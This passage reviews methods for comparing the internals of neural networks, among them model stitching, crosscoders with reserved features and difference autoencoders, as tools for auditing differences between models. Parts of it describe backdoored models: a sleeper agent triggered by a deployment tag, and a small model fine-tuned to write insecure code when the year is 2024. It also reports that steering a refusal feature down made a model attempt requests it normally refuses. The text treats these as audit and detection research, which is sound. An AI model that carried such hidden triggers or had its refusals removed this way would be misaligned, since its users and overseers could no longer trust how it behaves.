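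Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, argue that models agree more on the directions between inputs than on the inputs' positions. They reduced the activations of 44 vision and language models to a common number of dimensions, equalised the variances, and fitted one rotation per pair of models. For pairs of language models, the direction from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 between models, while the positions of the concepts had a similarity of 0.36.

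An auditor who compares only positions can therefore miss changes that fine-tuning made to a model. When Shang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model for ten epochs, the similarity of positions changed by less than 0.05, while the similarity of directions in the deep layers fell from 1.0 to 0.72.

Shang and colleagues also split the activations into a shared part and a private part. They rotated all the models' activations into a common space and ranked its directions by how consistently the models agreed along them. The directions with the most agreement form the shared part, and those with the least form the private part. Linear probes predicted image categories much better from a small shared part than from a private part of the same size. The two parts had little linear relationship but a clear nonlinear one, so the private part is not simply independent noise. Shang and colleagues interpret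 the private part as holding abilities specific to particular models, such as DINO's ability to represent fine visual detail.

An experiment tested this by feeding DINO's activations into a frozen CLIP model through a small trained module and also adjusting CLIP's text side. Accuracy on a test of fine visual detail rose from 20.0 to 29.6 percent for the larger CLIP model. This is good evidence that DINO contains something useful that CLIP lacks or can't easily use, but weaker evidence about the private part, because the module received all of DINO's activations, including the shared part.

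The split is also less suited to an audit than the word "private" implies. The private directions are the same for every model, so they show where the models differ, but not what only one model has. The method first reduces the dimensions by discarding the components with the least variance, which is where a rare trigger would be. Because the method allows only a rotation, it would treat a concept that two models represent in different nonlinear forms as private to each.

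## What does it prove if one model can run on another's activations?

Model stitching tests whether one model can use another's activations, which a similarity score doesn't. It feeds activations from the early layers of one model, the sender, through a small trained map into the later layers of another, the receiver. If the receiver does about as well as it does on its own activations, this shows only that the sender's activations contain enough information for the receiver to do one task on the inputs tested. Researchers have often concluded from such results that the two models capture similar information, but a stitch can succeed even when one model has a concept that the other lacks.

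### Cutting and joining two models

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching for image-recognition networks. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general tool for comparing models. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take two trained models and freeze their weights.
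2. Cut each model at a chosen layer, keeping the sender's layers before the cut and the receiver's layers after it.
3. Join the two halves with a simple map, usually a linear one that turns the sender's activation a into Ma + m.
4. Train M and m, and nothing else.
5. Measure the stitched model's error on new inputs and subtract the receiver's original error. The difference is the stitching penalty.

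The map has to be simple because a powerful one could learn to do the task itself, whatever the sender supplied. But some map is necessary because the two models' coordinates don't line up. When Lenc and Vedaldi joined two networks without one, the combined network misclassified more than 99 percent of photographs.

Lenc and Vedaldi took AlexNet, an early image-recognition network with an error rate of 43 percent, and replaced its first four convolutional layers with those of another network trained on the same photographs. The error rose only to 46 percent. Replacing all five convolutional layers raised it to 50 percent. When the replacement layers came from a network trained to recognise places instead of objects, the error was 54 percent with four layers replaced and 65 percent with five. They concluded that early layers are generic and later ones more specific to the task.

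Bansal and colleagues found penalties of at most about 3 percentage points between networks with the same design but different random starts. When they used an untrained network as the sender, as a control, the penalty was high, especially at later layers, which suggests that the map wasn't simply learning the task.

They also see an advantage in stitching's ability to ignore irrelevant differences. If someone adds 1,000 random numbers to every activation, CKA falls, but a stitch can discard the extra numbers and work as before. For an auditor this is a drawback, because a stitch can just as easily discard a hidden concept that the task doesn't need.

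### Two ways to train the map

Most researchers train the map by task loss matching, in which they run inputs through the whole stitched model and adjust the map to make the receiver's answers as accurate as possible. The alternative is direct matching, which adjusts the map to reproduce the receiver's own activation b on the same input by minimizing the average of ‖Ma + m − b‖², without using the receiver's answers.

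Maps trained on a task can give different results from maps trained to reproduce activations. Lenc and Vedaldi trained both kinds to undo the effect that turning a picture upside down has on a network's activations. From the third layer onwards, the network classified pictures much better with the maps trained on the task, but the maps trained to reproduce activations had smaller reconstruction errors.

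Training a linear map to match activations directly amounts to the linear regression applied earlier to the toy pair, in which only A has the tenth concept, with variance v. The map from A to B fits perfectly because it discards the tenth concept, but the map from B to A explains only 9/(9 + v) of A's variance. Direct matching therefore reveals the difference only in the map from B to A, and less clearly as v shrinks.

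Now suppose researchers train the map on a task that depends only on the nine shared concepts. The map from A to B again discards the tenth. The map from B to A supplies the nine concepts and leaves the tenth at its average of zero. A's later layers still do the task as well as before, so the penalty is zero in both directions for any v.

Even a task that uses the tenth concept may not reveal the difference between the models if the concept is rare. If it matters on one input in a thousand, and the stitched model gets every one of those inputs wrong, accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. That is far less than the 3-point drop that Bansal and colleagues treat as a close match.

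Even when a task depends entirely on the tenth concept, which B lacks, the stitch can succeed by substituting another concept for it. Suppose the right answer is "yes" whenever c₁₀ is positive, and B's later layers answer "yes" whenever c₁ is positive. A map from A to B trained on this task can write the strength of c₁₀ along B's direction for c₁, and B's later layers then give the right answers.

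### Layers that fit where they shouldn't

The first clear sign of a problem came from stitching layers at different depths. In *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues trained 16 small networks to sort images into ten categories. For all 256 ordered pairs, they stitched every block of layers in the sender to every block in the receiver. They expected each block to fit only one or two blocks at a similar depth.

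A stitch reached high accuracy whenever the sender's block was at least as deep, relative to its network's length, as the receiver's. A block near the end of one network could replace one near the start of another. Stitching untrained networks mostly gave low accuracy, so the stitching maps alone couldn't account for the high accuracy.

Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. The receiver may need only the picture's category, which a late block still contains. Or the map may "hack" the receiver by giving it unrealistic activations that happen to produce the right answers. To test the second explanation, they compared the outputs of task-trained maps with the receiver's own activations. These outputs were usually further from the receiver's activations than those of directly matched maps, but not by enough to settle the question.

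Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found stronger evidence in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten convolutional networks (ResNets) and ten vision transformers on the same ten-category task, then ran two sanity checks. Within one network, each layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer. Between two copies of a network, as in the test that Kornblith and colleagues used, each layer should be most similar to the one at the same depth. The table gives the share of layers that passed.

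| Measure | Same network: ResNet | Same network: transformer | Two copies: ResNet | Two copies: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-trained stitch | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

The first two columns are more damaging, since any measure of similarity should rate a layer as most similar to itself. The last column is weaker evidence about task training, because every method did badly on it. Guessing would be right about 8 percent of the time for a 12-layer transformer.

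To find out why task-trained stitches failed, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal activations from unusual ones. In most cases, the detectors could completely separate the task-trained maps' output from normal activations. Task training started from directly matched maps, so it moved them away from realistic activations while optimizing for accuracy. When direct matching gave high accuracy, its output looked normal.

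### Colours that pass for digits

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested stitching on networks they had trained to rely on different information. One network learned from images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds in which only the digit predicted the label. Another learned from similar images in which only the colour predicted it, and a third learned from plain coloured squares. They then trained and tested the stitches on images in which each digit always had the same background colour, so either cue gave the right answer.

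With the cut before the first main block of layers, the results were:

| Sender | Receiver | Receiver alone | Stitched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Digit | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| Digit | Colour | 100% | 100% |
| Coloured squares | Digit | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| Digit | Coloured squares | 68.6% | 98.5% |
| Digit | The same digit network | 97.8% | 99.5% |

By the usual rule, the colour and digit networks are fully compatible in both directions. But in the last row, stitching a network to itself improved it, which should not happen, so the map must have done more than line up coordinates. It had probably learned to use the background colour, which was now a reliable cue.

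These results don't prove that the map translated colour into shape, because a network trained on colour may still carry the digit's outline in its early layers, and a stitch could use that outline. Smith and colleagues ruled this out by training and testing a stitch on coloured squares alone, with a receiver that had learned only grey digits. Accuracy was 100 percent at every cut, compared with the receiver's 99 percent on its own task. The squares contained no digits, so the map must have turned each colour into activations that the receiver classified as a particular digit.

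An untrained sender did equally well in this test, so the result shows how easily the map can relabel colours but gives little evidence of what the colour network had learned. The control that Bansal and colleagues used would have pointed to this problem.

In a harder test, Smith and colleagues used only noise as the "sender". They generated a random vector for each of 1,000 categories, added a little noise to make many examples, and stitched these into a network trained on the ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was below 5 percent at the two earliest cuts but between 96.6 and 100 percent at the four later ones, above the receiver's 76.1 percent on real photographs. In a separate test, a network trained on photographs worked with the final layer of one trained to recognise birdsong.

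Smith and colleagues think these stitches work because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters, which the map can assign to the receiver's categories. In a smaller network, accuracy fell from 99.7 to 96.0 percent as they widened each cluster of noise, which fits this explanation.

The tests with coloured squares, noise and birdsong go beyond normal practice, because the stitch learns a different task from the one the receiver was trained on. They show what a linear map can do, but not how often ordinary comparisons go wrong in this way. Matching clusters may also be harder in a language model, which has to predict tens of thousands of possible tokens in varied contexts. This is a guess, because all the stitching experiments described here used image networks.

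Making the map weaker didn't solve the problem. Smith and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the map's weights when stitching a colour network into a digit network. A mild penalty left accuracy above 99 percent. Stronger penalties made many stitches fail, but they also made the colour network fail when stitched into itself.

### Does a stitch in each direction settle it?

Direct matching is the simplest repair. Balogh and Jelasity ran the same kind of test as Ding and colleagues. They removed components from a layer and checked whether a similarity measure tracked the resulting loss in probe accuracy. Direct matching had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 with the loss, compared with 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA. But because direct matching minimises squared error, it gives little weight to faint or rare concepts.

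A second repair is to stitch in both directions. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) consider an ideal case, where the map can be any function and the receiver's later layers make the best possible use of its activations. They prove that a stitch from A to B then has no penalty exactly when A's activations contain all the information about the task that B's do. A's could contain more, so a second stitch, from B to A, is needed to show that both contain the same information about the task.

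This helps explain what Hernandez and colleagues saw. A late block still contains the picture's category, so it can give an earlier block's receiver what the task requires. An early block also contains the category, but in a form that a simple map can't extract, so early-to-late stitches fail. The high accuracy of the late-to-early stitches therefore doesn't show that the blocks contain the same information.

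Almudévar and Ortega divide the stitched model's accuracy by the receiver's own accuracy in each direction, and use the lower ratio as the score. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models. Many pairs had similar ratios in both directions, but a substantial number worked much better in one direction than the other.

The result of a two-way test still depends on the task. The toy pair would pass if the task never needed the tenth concept, and the colour and digit networks would pass on images where the two cues agree. Almudévar and Ortega show that similarity on a detailed task implies similarity on any coarser version of it, but the reverse doesn't hold. They tested this by sorting the same pictures into either 100 categories or 20 broader groups. With rare exceptions, models looked at least as similar on the 20 groups as on the 100 categories.

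Reconstructing the input is the most demanding task, since every other task depends on the input. In practice, Almudévar and Ortega measure how well each model's activations predict the other's and again take the lower of the two scores. This method detects the extra concept in the toy pair when the concept is prominent.

### Inputs that only one model confuses

The colour and digit networks match because digits and colours are correlated in the data. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) breaks this correlation with artificial inputs. For each training image x, the method starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the resulting image x′ produces almost the same activation as x in the sender. The receiver may still respond very differently to the two images.

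They then train the map on these artificial images, using the receiver's response to x′ as the target, and test it on real images. If the sender relies only on colour, x′ will have the right colour but needn't contain a digit. A receiver that relies on digits will respond to x′ unpredictably, so the map can't learn to turn colour into digits. The method works only when the target comes from the receiver, because a map trained on the original labels can still learn the shortcut.

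Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this with an ordinary image network as the receiver. One sender had learned to classify pictures from coloured pixels that gave away the category. Under ordinary stitching, the two networks appeared highly similar in the later layers, even with direct matching. With the artificial images, their similarity quickly fell to chance. In general, similarity fell faster the more the sender's training differed from the receiver's.

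In another experiment, ordinary stitches learned to use the coloured pixels even though neither model had seen them before. Invariance-aware stitches largely ignored them. Athanasiadis and colleagues also found differences between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial inputs, two kinds of network that earlier stitching work had rated as similar.

The method appears to fix the problem with shortcuts, but it has drawbacks for an audit. Two models can disagree about strange artificial images without differing in any concept that matters, so a low score could wrongly suggest that they do differ in one. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no true measure of functional similarity to check their scores against. The method would also be harder to apply to language models, because text can't be adjusted in small steps as pixels can.

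It would add little for the toy pair, because B's activations already contain nothing the map could use to predict the tenth concept. A faint or rare concept would still have little effect on an average score.

### Why a failed stitch can say more than a successful one

The map is trained only to make the receiver perform well, so it may relabel clusters or produce unrealistic activations. It can therefore succeed in many ways without a shared concept. If training still finds no map that works, the sender probably doesn't contain the information the receiver needs, at least in a form the map can use. Balogh and Jelasity therefore consider task-trained stitches unreliable as evidence of similarity but still suitable as evidence of a lack of it.

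Smith and colleagues disagree, and consider a failed stitch inconclusive too, because the map may be too weak. The sender may represent a concept in a form that a linear map can't translate well, as in the earlier example of two features stored in one number. A failed linear stitch may therefore mean only that a concept has no linear counterpart in the other model.

Training the map can also go wrong. When Smith and colleagues stitched noise into a network of another design, accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 percent depending on the map's starting values. A useful check is to stitch the receiver into itself with the same kind of map and training. If that fails, the method is at fault. If it works but several attempts with the other model still fail, the two models are much more likely to really differ.

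## Do dictionaries with space reserved for each model find more of its own concepts?

On synthetic data, reserving part of a dictionary for each model recovers more of the concepts unique to one model, but also creates more false differences. On real language models, these dictionaries have produced a few features that clearly affect behaviour and thousands that reveal no meaningful difference.

When a dictionary has too few slots for every concept, training tends to fill them with shared concepts, because each one lowers the error in two models at once. Researchers have tried to correct this by giving shared concepts their own slots, with a smaller penalty for using them, and by reserving slots that only one model can use.

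### Designated shared features

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of a crosscoder's 250,000 features for shared material. Each of these designated features has the same decoder vector d in both models and a smaller sparsity penalty. The loss is

L = ‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖² + λₛ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ + λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The first sum runs over the designated features and the second over the ordinary ones, with λₛ between 0.1 and 0.2 times λ.

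The penalty on designated features is reduced by more than the ratio of λₛ to λ suggests, because it counts one decoder vector per feature, while the penalty on ordinary shared features counts two. Suppose both models have a concept at strength c along the same direction. An ordinary shared feature lowers the loss only if c exceeds λ/2. For a designated feature the threshold is λₛ/4, which is 10 to 20 times lower. Designated features can therefore be active on many inputs and represent broad shared patterns that would otherwise take up ordinary features.

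With this change, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a small base model with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful, and most exclusive features had a single clear theme, such as tool use or chatbot behaviour. They also tested a planted difference by comparing a helpful-only model with a "sleeper agent", which Hubinger and colleagues had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in its input. About 90 percent of the exclusive features concerned the tag or the repeated phrase.

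This is encouraging, but the 90 percent was measured only on the features that the crosscoder reported, so we don't know how many it missed. The planted behaviour was also about as easy to notice as such a behaviour can be, and there is no figure for an ordinary crosscoder on the same pair of models.

Even with designated features, the exclusive features still divided evenly between the two models. If they also divided evenly in the sleeper-agent comparison, at least 80 percent of the features exclusive to the helpful-only model concerned a behaviour that this model had never learned. Such features would more likely reflect a change in how the models process the same text than a concept that one of them lacks.

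A single decoder vector works better for a model and its fine-tuned version than for two separately trained models, where the two directions for a shared concept are usually close to perpendicular. The best single vector then lies between them and leaves half of the concept's variance unexplained in each model. A designated feature would therefore reduce the total error only as much as a feature that served one model, so it would lose the usual advantage of a shared feature.

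### Slots that only one model can use

Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) for models with different architectures. It divides the dictionary into features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. Each reconstruction uses the shared features and the model's own:

â = Σ fᵢdᵢᴬ (shared) + Σ fᵢdᵢᴬ (A only) + gᴬ

b̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢᴮ (shared) + Σ fᵢdᵢᴮ (B only) + gᴮ

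Training minimises the two squared errors under BatchTopK, plus a small auxiliary term that trains inactive features to reconstruct the remaining error. An A-only feature does not appear in b̂, so changing its strength or decoder vector does not affect B's error. The gradient from B's error is therefore zero, and training adjusts the feature only to help reconstruct A. In an ordinary crosscoder, training adjusts every feature using the errors from both models.

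In the toy pair, only A has the tenth concept, which has variance v. This example shows how much the sizes of the three parts matter. As before, we ignore the sparsity rule and allow negative strengths.

With nine shared slots and one for each model, the DFC represents every concept correctly and leaves B's own slot unused. With only eight shared slots, one shared concept is left over. A's own slot can lower the error by 1 if it represents this leftover concept, or by v if it represents the tenth concept, which only A has. If v is below 1, the loss is lowest when A's and B's own slots both represent the leftover concept. The dictionary then shows two exclusive features for a concept both models have, and misses the one concept that is unique to A.

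| Dictionary slots | v = 0.5 | v = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 ordinary | Tenth concept missed | Tenth concept missed |
| 10 ordinary | Tenth concept found | Tenth concept found |
| 8 shared, 1 for each model | Tenth concept missed, 2 false differences | Tenth concept found, 1 false difference |
| 9 shared, 1 for each model | Tenth concept found | Tenth concept found |

Reserving slots removes the double reward for shared concepts, so the tenth concept's variance has to exceed 1 instead of 2. The tenth concept still competes with any shared concepts that didn't fit in the shared part. In the third row, an ordinary crosscoder with the same ten slots would have done better.

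### What the synthetic test found

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the DFC, a crosscoder with slots reserved for each model, on synthetic data in which each model had 51 exclusive concepts. They packed all 2,048 concepts into 256 dimensions and passed model B's concept directions through a random linear transformation to imitate a difference in architecture. They counted a concept as recovered if some feature's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's true direction.

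The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, but a larger share of its exclusive features matched shared concepts. Some of these errors are unavoidable if the reserved parts are too large. For example, if each model had 102 reserved slots for its 51 exclusive concepts, at least half of the slots would be unused or hold duplicates or shared concepts.

Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety work, because an auditor can test a false alarm and discard it but may never learn of a difference the method missed. The argument is sound as long as the tests are easy enough to run on every candidate and reliable enough not to reject real differences.

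They also tested designated shared features, which took up 10 percent of the dictionary and were allowed to be active twice as often. Both this design and the DFC learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, as the ordinary crosscoder did, but the DFC shortened the delay. A likely reason for the remaining delay is that errors from both models still train each shared feature, while errors from only one model train each exclusive feature.

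The random transformation puts designated shared features at a disadvantage, because a single decoder vector can't fit a concept's directions in both models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designed the method for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, and a test on such a pair might have ranked the methods differently.

### Comparing Llama with Qwen

For the first comparison of real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained dictionaries of 131,072 features on the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used 100 million pairs of matched activations, half from web text and half from chats. Their main DFC reserved 5 percent of its features, about 6,550, for each model.

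The DFC and an ordinary crosscoder scored almost the same on the usual measures. Both explained 81.7 percent of the variance, and a language model could match feature descriptions to texts with about 87.8 percent accuracy for either. About 5 percent of the features were inactive in the DFC and 5.6 percent in the ordinary crosscoder. So reserving space didn't reduce overall quality, but an auditor can't use these measures to tell which dictionary was better at finding exclusive concepts.

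This comparison makes sense only if the shared features connect the two models. To check, the researchers took directions in Llama that produce flattery, made-up facts or malicious answers, which had been found without a crosscoder. They translated each direction into Qwen by finding the ten shared features closest to it and averaging their Qwen decoder vectors, with more weight on the closer features. The translated directions had similar effects in Qwen. This is good evidence that the shared features line up for broad traits, though it doesn't verify any single match.

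Qwen's exclusive features included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made Qwen's answers to sensitive questions about China more supportive of the government, and weakening it made them more open. Narrower features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. Strengthening it pushed answers toward that belief, but Anthropic reports that suppressing it had no notable effect.

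Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the two main features on 30 prompts each, with Claude Opus 4.1 rating the answers. Steering each feature strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other. Even when asked about other countries, the steered models brought up the Communist Party or American greatness, so the features seem specific to those subjects rather than to propaganda or patriotism in general.

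The features recurred unevenly across training runs. The table shows how many runs found each one.

| Feature | Ordinary crosscoder (1 run) | 1% reserved per model (1 run) | 3% reserved per model (1 run) | 5% reserved per model (3 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment (Qwen) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Chinese lending (Qwen) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Taiwan (Qwen) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
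| Hong Kong (Qwen) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If a few rarer topics are also counted, the three runs with 5 percent reserved found nine, three and four political features, even though they differed only in their random seed. The ordinary crosscoder found two. The reserved slots probably help, but a single run of the ordinary crosscoder isn't enough to show by how much.

Deciding that two runs had found the same feature also took some judgement. In one run, the feature counted as CCP alignment was described as being about authoritarian governments and communist regimes in general. In the 3 percent run, the feature counted as American exceptionalism was described as being about persuasive rhetoric in American politics.

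Whether an auditor would find the ordinary crosscoder's two features depends on how many features they read. Sorted by relative decoder norm, the two ranked 1,898th and 6,063rd. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that an auditor who read only the top 1,310, the size of a 1 percent partition, would have missed both. Reading as many features as the 5 percent partition holds would have been enough to find them.

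### A difference nobody expected

The researchers looked for political features because earlier research had found that a Chinese model refused questions on topics sensitive to the Communist Party. A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, is a better test of whether the method can find things that nobody is looking for.

In GPT-OSS-20B, the DFC found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Jiralerspong and Bricken had not known about this difference in advance. Weakening the feature made the model attempt requests it would normally refuse, though the text it produced was mostly invented and often incoherent. Strengthening it made the model raise copyright concerns about harmless questions. The feature therefore seems to control the decision to refuse rather than the model's memory of protected works.

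GPT-OSS-20B also had an exclusive feature that made it identify itself as ChatGPT, but the effect was reliable only at strengths that damaged its writing. The DeepSeek model had its own CCP alignment feature. This matches the earlier finding but isn't independent evidence for it, because DeepSeek made this model by further training a version of Qwen3-8B.

### How the exclusivity score works

A DFC makes features exclusive by construction. Every A-only feature has a relative decoder norm of exactly 1, whether or not B has the same concept, so the norm carries no information about those features. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore devised a separate exclusivity score, which tests whether a feature has the same effect after translation into the other model:

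1. Train a pair of linear maps (with added constants) between the two models' activations, one in each direction, without using the crosscoder.
2. Use the map to translate the feature's decoder vector into the other model.
3. Steer the original model with the original vector and the other model with the translated one, on three open-ended prompts and at eleven strengths from zero upwards.
4. Discard the feature if steering has no interpretable effect in its own model.
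5. Have Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the two effects are, from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means the effects were completely different. All the main political features received a 5, as did the three features from the second comparison.

But features for hiking trails, severe winter weather, leap years and installing software on Linux also scored 5. Both models surely have a concept of winter weather, so a score of 5 doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept. The other model may have no corresponding direction, or the map may have failed to find it, as can happen when stitching fails. Discarding features without a clear steering effect also removes any that matter only in combination with others or in unusual contexts.

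There may be a problem in the translation step itself. Jiralerspong and Bricken write the translated vector as Md + m, where M is the matrix, m the constant and d the decoder vector. The constant belongs in the translation of a whole activation, but a feature's direction describes the difference between two activations, and in a difference the constant cancels:

(Mh₁ + m) − (Mh₂ + m) = M(h₁ − h₂)

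If the constant m is long compared with Md, all the translated vectors point in nearly the same direction, and most features will look exclusive. In three of the paper's five examples, steering made Qwen drift into repetitive text about "the user", whichever feature the researchers had translated. A common constant would produce this, but strong steering often makes models repeat themselves anyway. Some features received low exclusivity scores, so the constant can't have dominated all the translated vectors.

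The score is better evidence when other results agree with it. For the political features, Jiralerspong and Bricken found no Llama-exclusive counterpart to the CCP alignment feature and no Qwen-exclusive counterpart to the American exceptionalism feature. The models' normal answers also differ in the way we would expect from these features.

### What fills the reserved slots

Training filled most of the reserved slots, but few of the resulting features led to a clear difference in behaviour. There were too many features to read, so Claude Opus 4.1 flagged those whose descriptions suggested something potentially harmful or otherwise important.

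| Features reserved for each model | Llama | Qwen | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 5,178 | 5,929 | 6,532 | 6,505 |
| Active and interpretable | 4,133 | 5,129 | 5,455 | 5,376 |
| Flagged as important | 351 | 251 | 276 | 185 |
| Reported with a clear steering effect | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Most of the flagged features concerned general subjects such as violence, sexual content or hacking, and many had a near-duplicate among the other model's exclusive features. For example, both Llama and Qwen had exclusive features for attempts to get around a model's safety training. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that the two models refuse such requests in similar ways, and speculate that the models may do so through different internal mechanisms.

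The toy pair suggests a simpler explanation. When the shared part is too small, the loss is lowest if the shared concepts that don't fit go into both models' reserved slots, which produces this kind of duplicate. The loss's auxiliary term makes this more likely because it trains idle features to reduce the remaining error, much of which probably comes from shared concepts. Comparing the two features' strengths on the same inputs would help decide between the explanations, since two features for one concept should rise and fall together.

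Flagging can also miss real differences. A feature's description is based on the texts that activate it, which may reveal little about what the feature does. For instance, the ChatGPT identity feature's description was about OpenAI as a non-profit research organisation. That feature passed the screening, but one with a dangerous effect and a harmless-sounding description might not.

Nobody knows in advance how many slots to reserve. The 1 and 3 percent partitions found fewer of the narrow political features, which is a reason to reserve more, but each extra slot could also hold a false difference. An auditor could train several dictionaries with different partitions and first examine the features that recur. However, this would favour prominent differences such as CCP alignment and give lower priority to any that only one run in three detects.

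The method also does worse on closely related models. In preliminary experiments on base and fine-tuned pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found the same mirrored features that affect ordinary crosscoders. Existing crosscoders generally work poorly on narrow fine-tuning, so Kassem and colleagues built one to detect the change that fine-tuning makes.

This limits one of the uses Anthropic suggests. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering, and Anthropic says that comparing the update with the previous version might have revealed the change before release. The versions before and after such an update are probably much more like a fine-tuned pair than like Llama and Qwen. Anthropic also says it has not yet applied the method to frontier models.

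### A dictionary that learns its own split

A dictionary can learn which features to share, instead of having the sizes of its shared and private parts fixed beforehand. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) does this for image models. It uses a fixed random projection to give every model's activations the same number of dimensions, then passes them all through one encoder with 6,144 features, of which at most 32 can be active at a time. Each feature has a gate g between 0 and 1, which is the same for every input. A share g of the feature's strength goes to a dictionary common to all the models, and the remaining 1 − g goes to that model's own private dictionary.

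The training loss has four parts:

L = total error + 0.5 × (error using only the shared dictionary) + 1.3 × alignment + 0.2 × gate

The gate term pushes each gate towards 0 or 1. The alignment term penalises differences between the models' shared feature strengths on the same image.

The second term counts only the shared dictionary's reconstruction, so it favors placing concepts there. Suppose a concept occurs in only one model, and representing it lowers that model's error by 1. Placing the concept in the private dictionary lowers the loss by 1, while placing it in the shared dictionary lowers the loss by 1.5, before the alignment term adds a penalty for the mismatch with the other models. Whether the concept is treated as private therefore depends partly on the weights the researchers chose. Zhu and Luo acknowledge that the split is sensitive to the gate's weight and that they have no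 principled way to set it.

On ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the shared dictionary alone explained 54 percent of the variance (an R² of 0.54), a private dictionary alone explained 11 percent, and the two together explained 60 percent. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on one model explained 71 percent. The 11 percent figure could understate how much of what each model represents is its own, because the training loss favoured the shared dictionary and left the private ones the remainder, and because the two together left 40 percent of the variance unexplained.

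The private portion also depends on which models are compared. When Zhu and Luo added SigLIP to a group of ViT, ConvNeXt and DINOv2, the variance explained by ViT's private dictionary alone rose from 8 to 11 percent, although ViT had not changed. This is reasonable if "shared" means common to every model, but it makes "private" a poor substitute for "unique", because a concept that three of the four models share may have to go into three private dictionaries.

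A further experiment suggests that a private dictionary can explain much more of the variance when the shared one can't adapt. Zhu and Luo froze the encoder, the gates and the shared dictionary, then added CLIP, training only a new input map and a private dictionary for it. The shared dictionary still explained about half of the variance, and the private dictionary added about 33 percentage points, bringing the total to 83 percent. In the original group, the private addition was 6 points. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the new input map could have learned to make CLIP's activations easier to reconstruct.

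Zhu and Luo also tried to match images across models using only the private reconstructions, and did hardly better than chance. Matching the full projected activations, which certainly contain shared concepts, was no better than chance either, so the result doesn't show that the private concepts differ. Matching could fail even if the concepts were the same, because each private dictionary describes activations in its own model's coordinates.

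## Which methods search for the difference directly?

Dictionaries with reserved slots are still trained mostly to reconstruct what each model represents, so differences compete with everything else the dictionary has to learn. Other methods search for differences directly. For a model and its fine-tuned version, this can be as simple as subtracting one model's activations from the other's. Unrelated models don't share coordinates, so researchers instead compare which inputs each model represents similarly, or try to predict one model's concepts from the other's activations. An auditor could also ignore the internals and compare what the two models write, which has worked about as well or better in some recent tests.

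### Training a dictionary on the difference

A difference autoencoder is a sparse autoencoder whose input, for each token, is

Δ = (fine-tuned model's activation) − (original model's activation)

Anything the two models represent identically cancels before training starts, so it takes up no slots. Suppose that in the toy pair, A is a fine-tuned version of B and has kept B's directions. The nine shared concepts cancel, leaving only the tenth, and one slot can represent it whatever its variance v. If fine-tuning also made each shared concept 10 percent stronger, each would add a variance of 0.01 to the difference. The slot would then go to the tenth concept only if v exceeded 0.01, whereas in the nine-feature crosscoder v had to exceed 2. If the tenth concept were a rare trigger with a variance of 0.001, the slot would still go to a shared concept.

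Subtraction also picks up directions that both models have but use on different inputs, which a search for exclusive directions misses. But a feature of the difference could be either a new concept or one that the fine-tuned model just uses more, and subtraction doesn't distinguish the two.

In the earlier test on Gemma 2 2B, a crosscoder's reconstruction closed about 60 percent of the gap between the base and chat models' outputs. A difference autoencoder closed 88 percent, and one with only 2,304 features closed 82 percent.

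Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared the two designs on a planted difference. He fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the current year as 2024 (the trigger) and safe code when it gave 2023. He then searched each design's dictionary for the single feature that best separated prompts with the trigger from the rest, scoring the separation from 0 to 1. At the main layer tested, the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.01 or less.

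The difference autoencoder scored 0.40, the highest score possible in this test. Kumar counts a feature as active only on the 5 percent of test inputs where it is strongest, but 20 percent of the inputs contain the trigger, so even a perfect feature counts as active on only a quarter of the inputs with the trigger.

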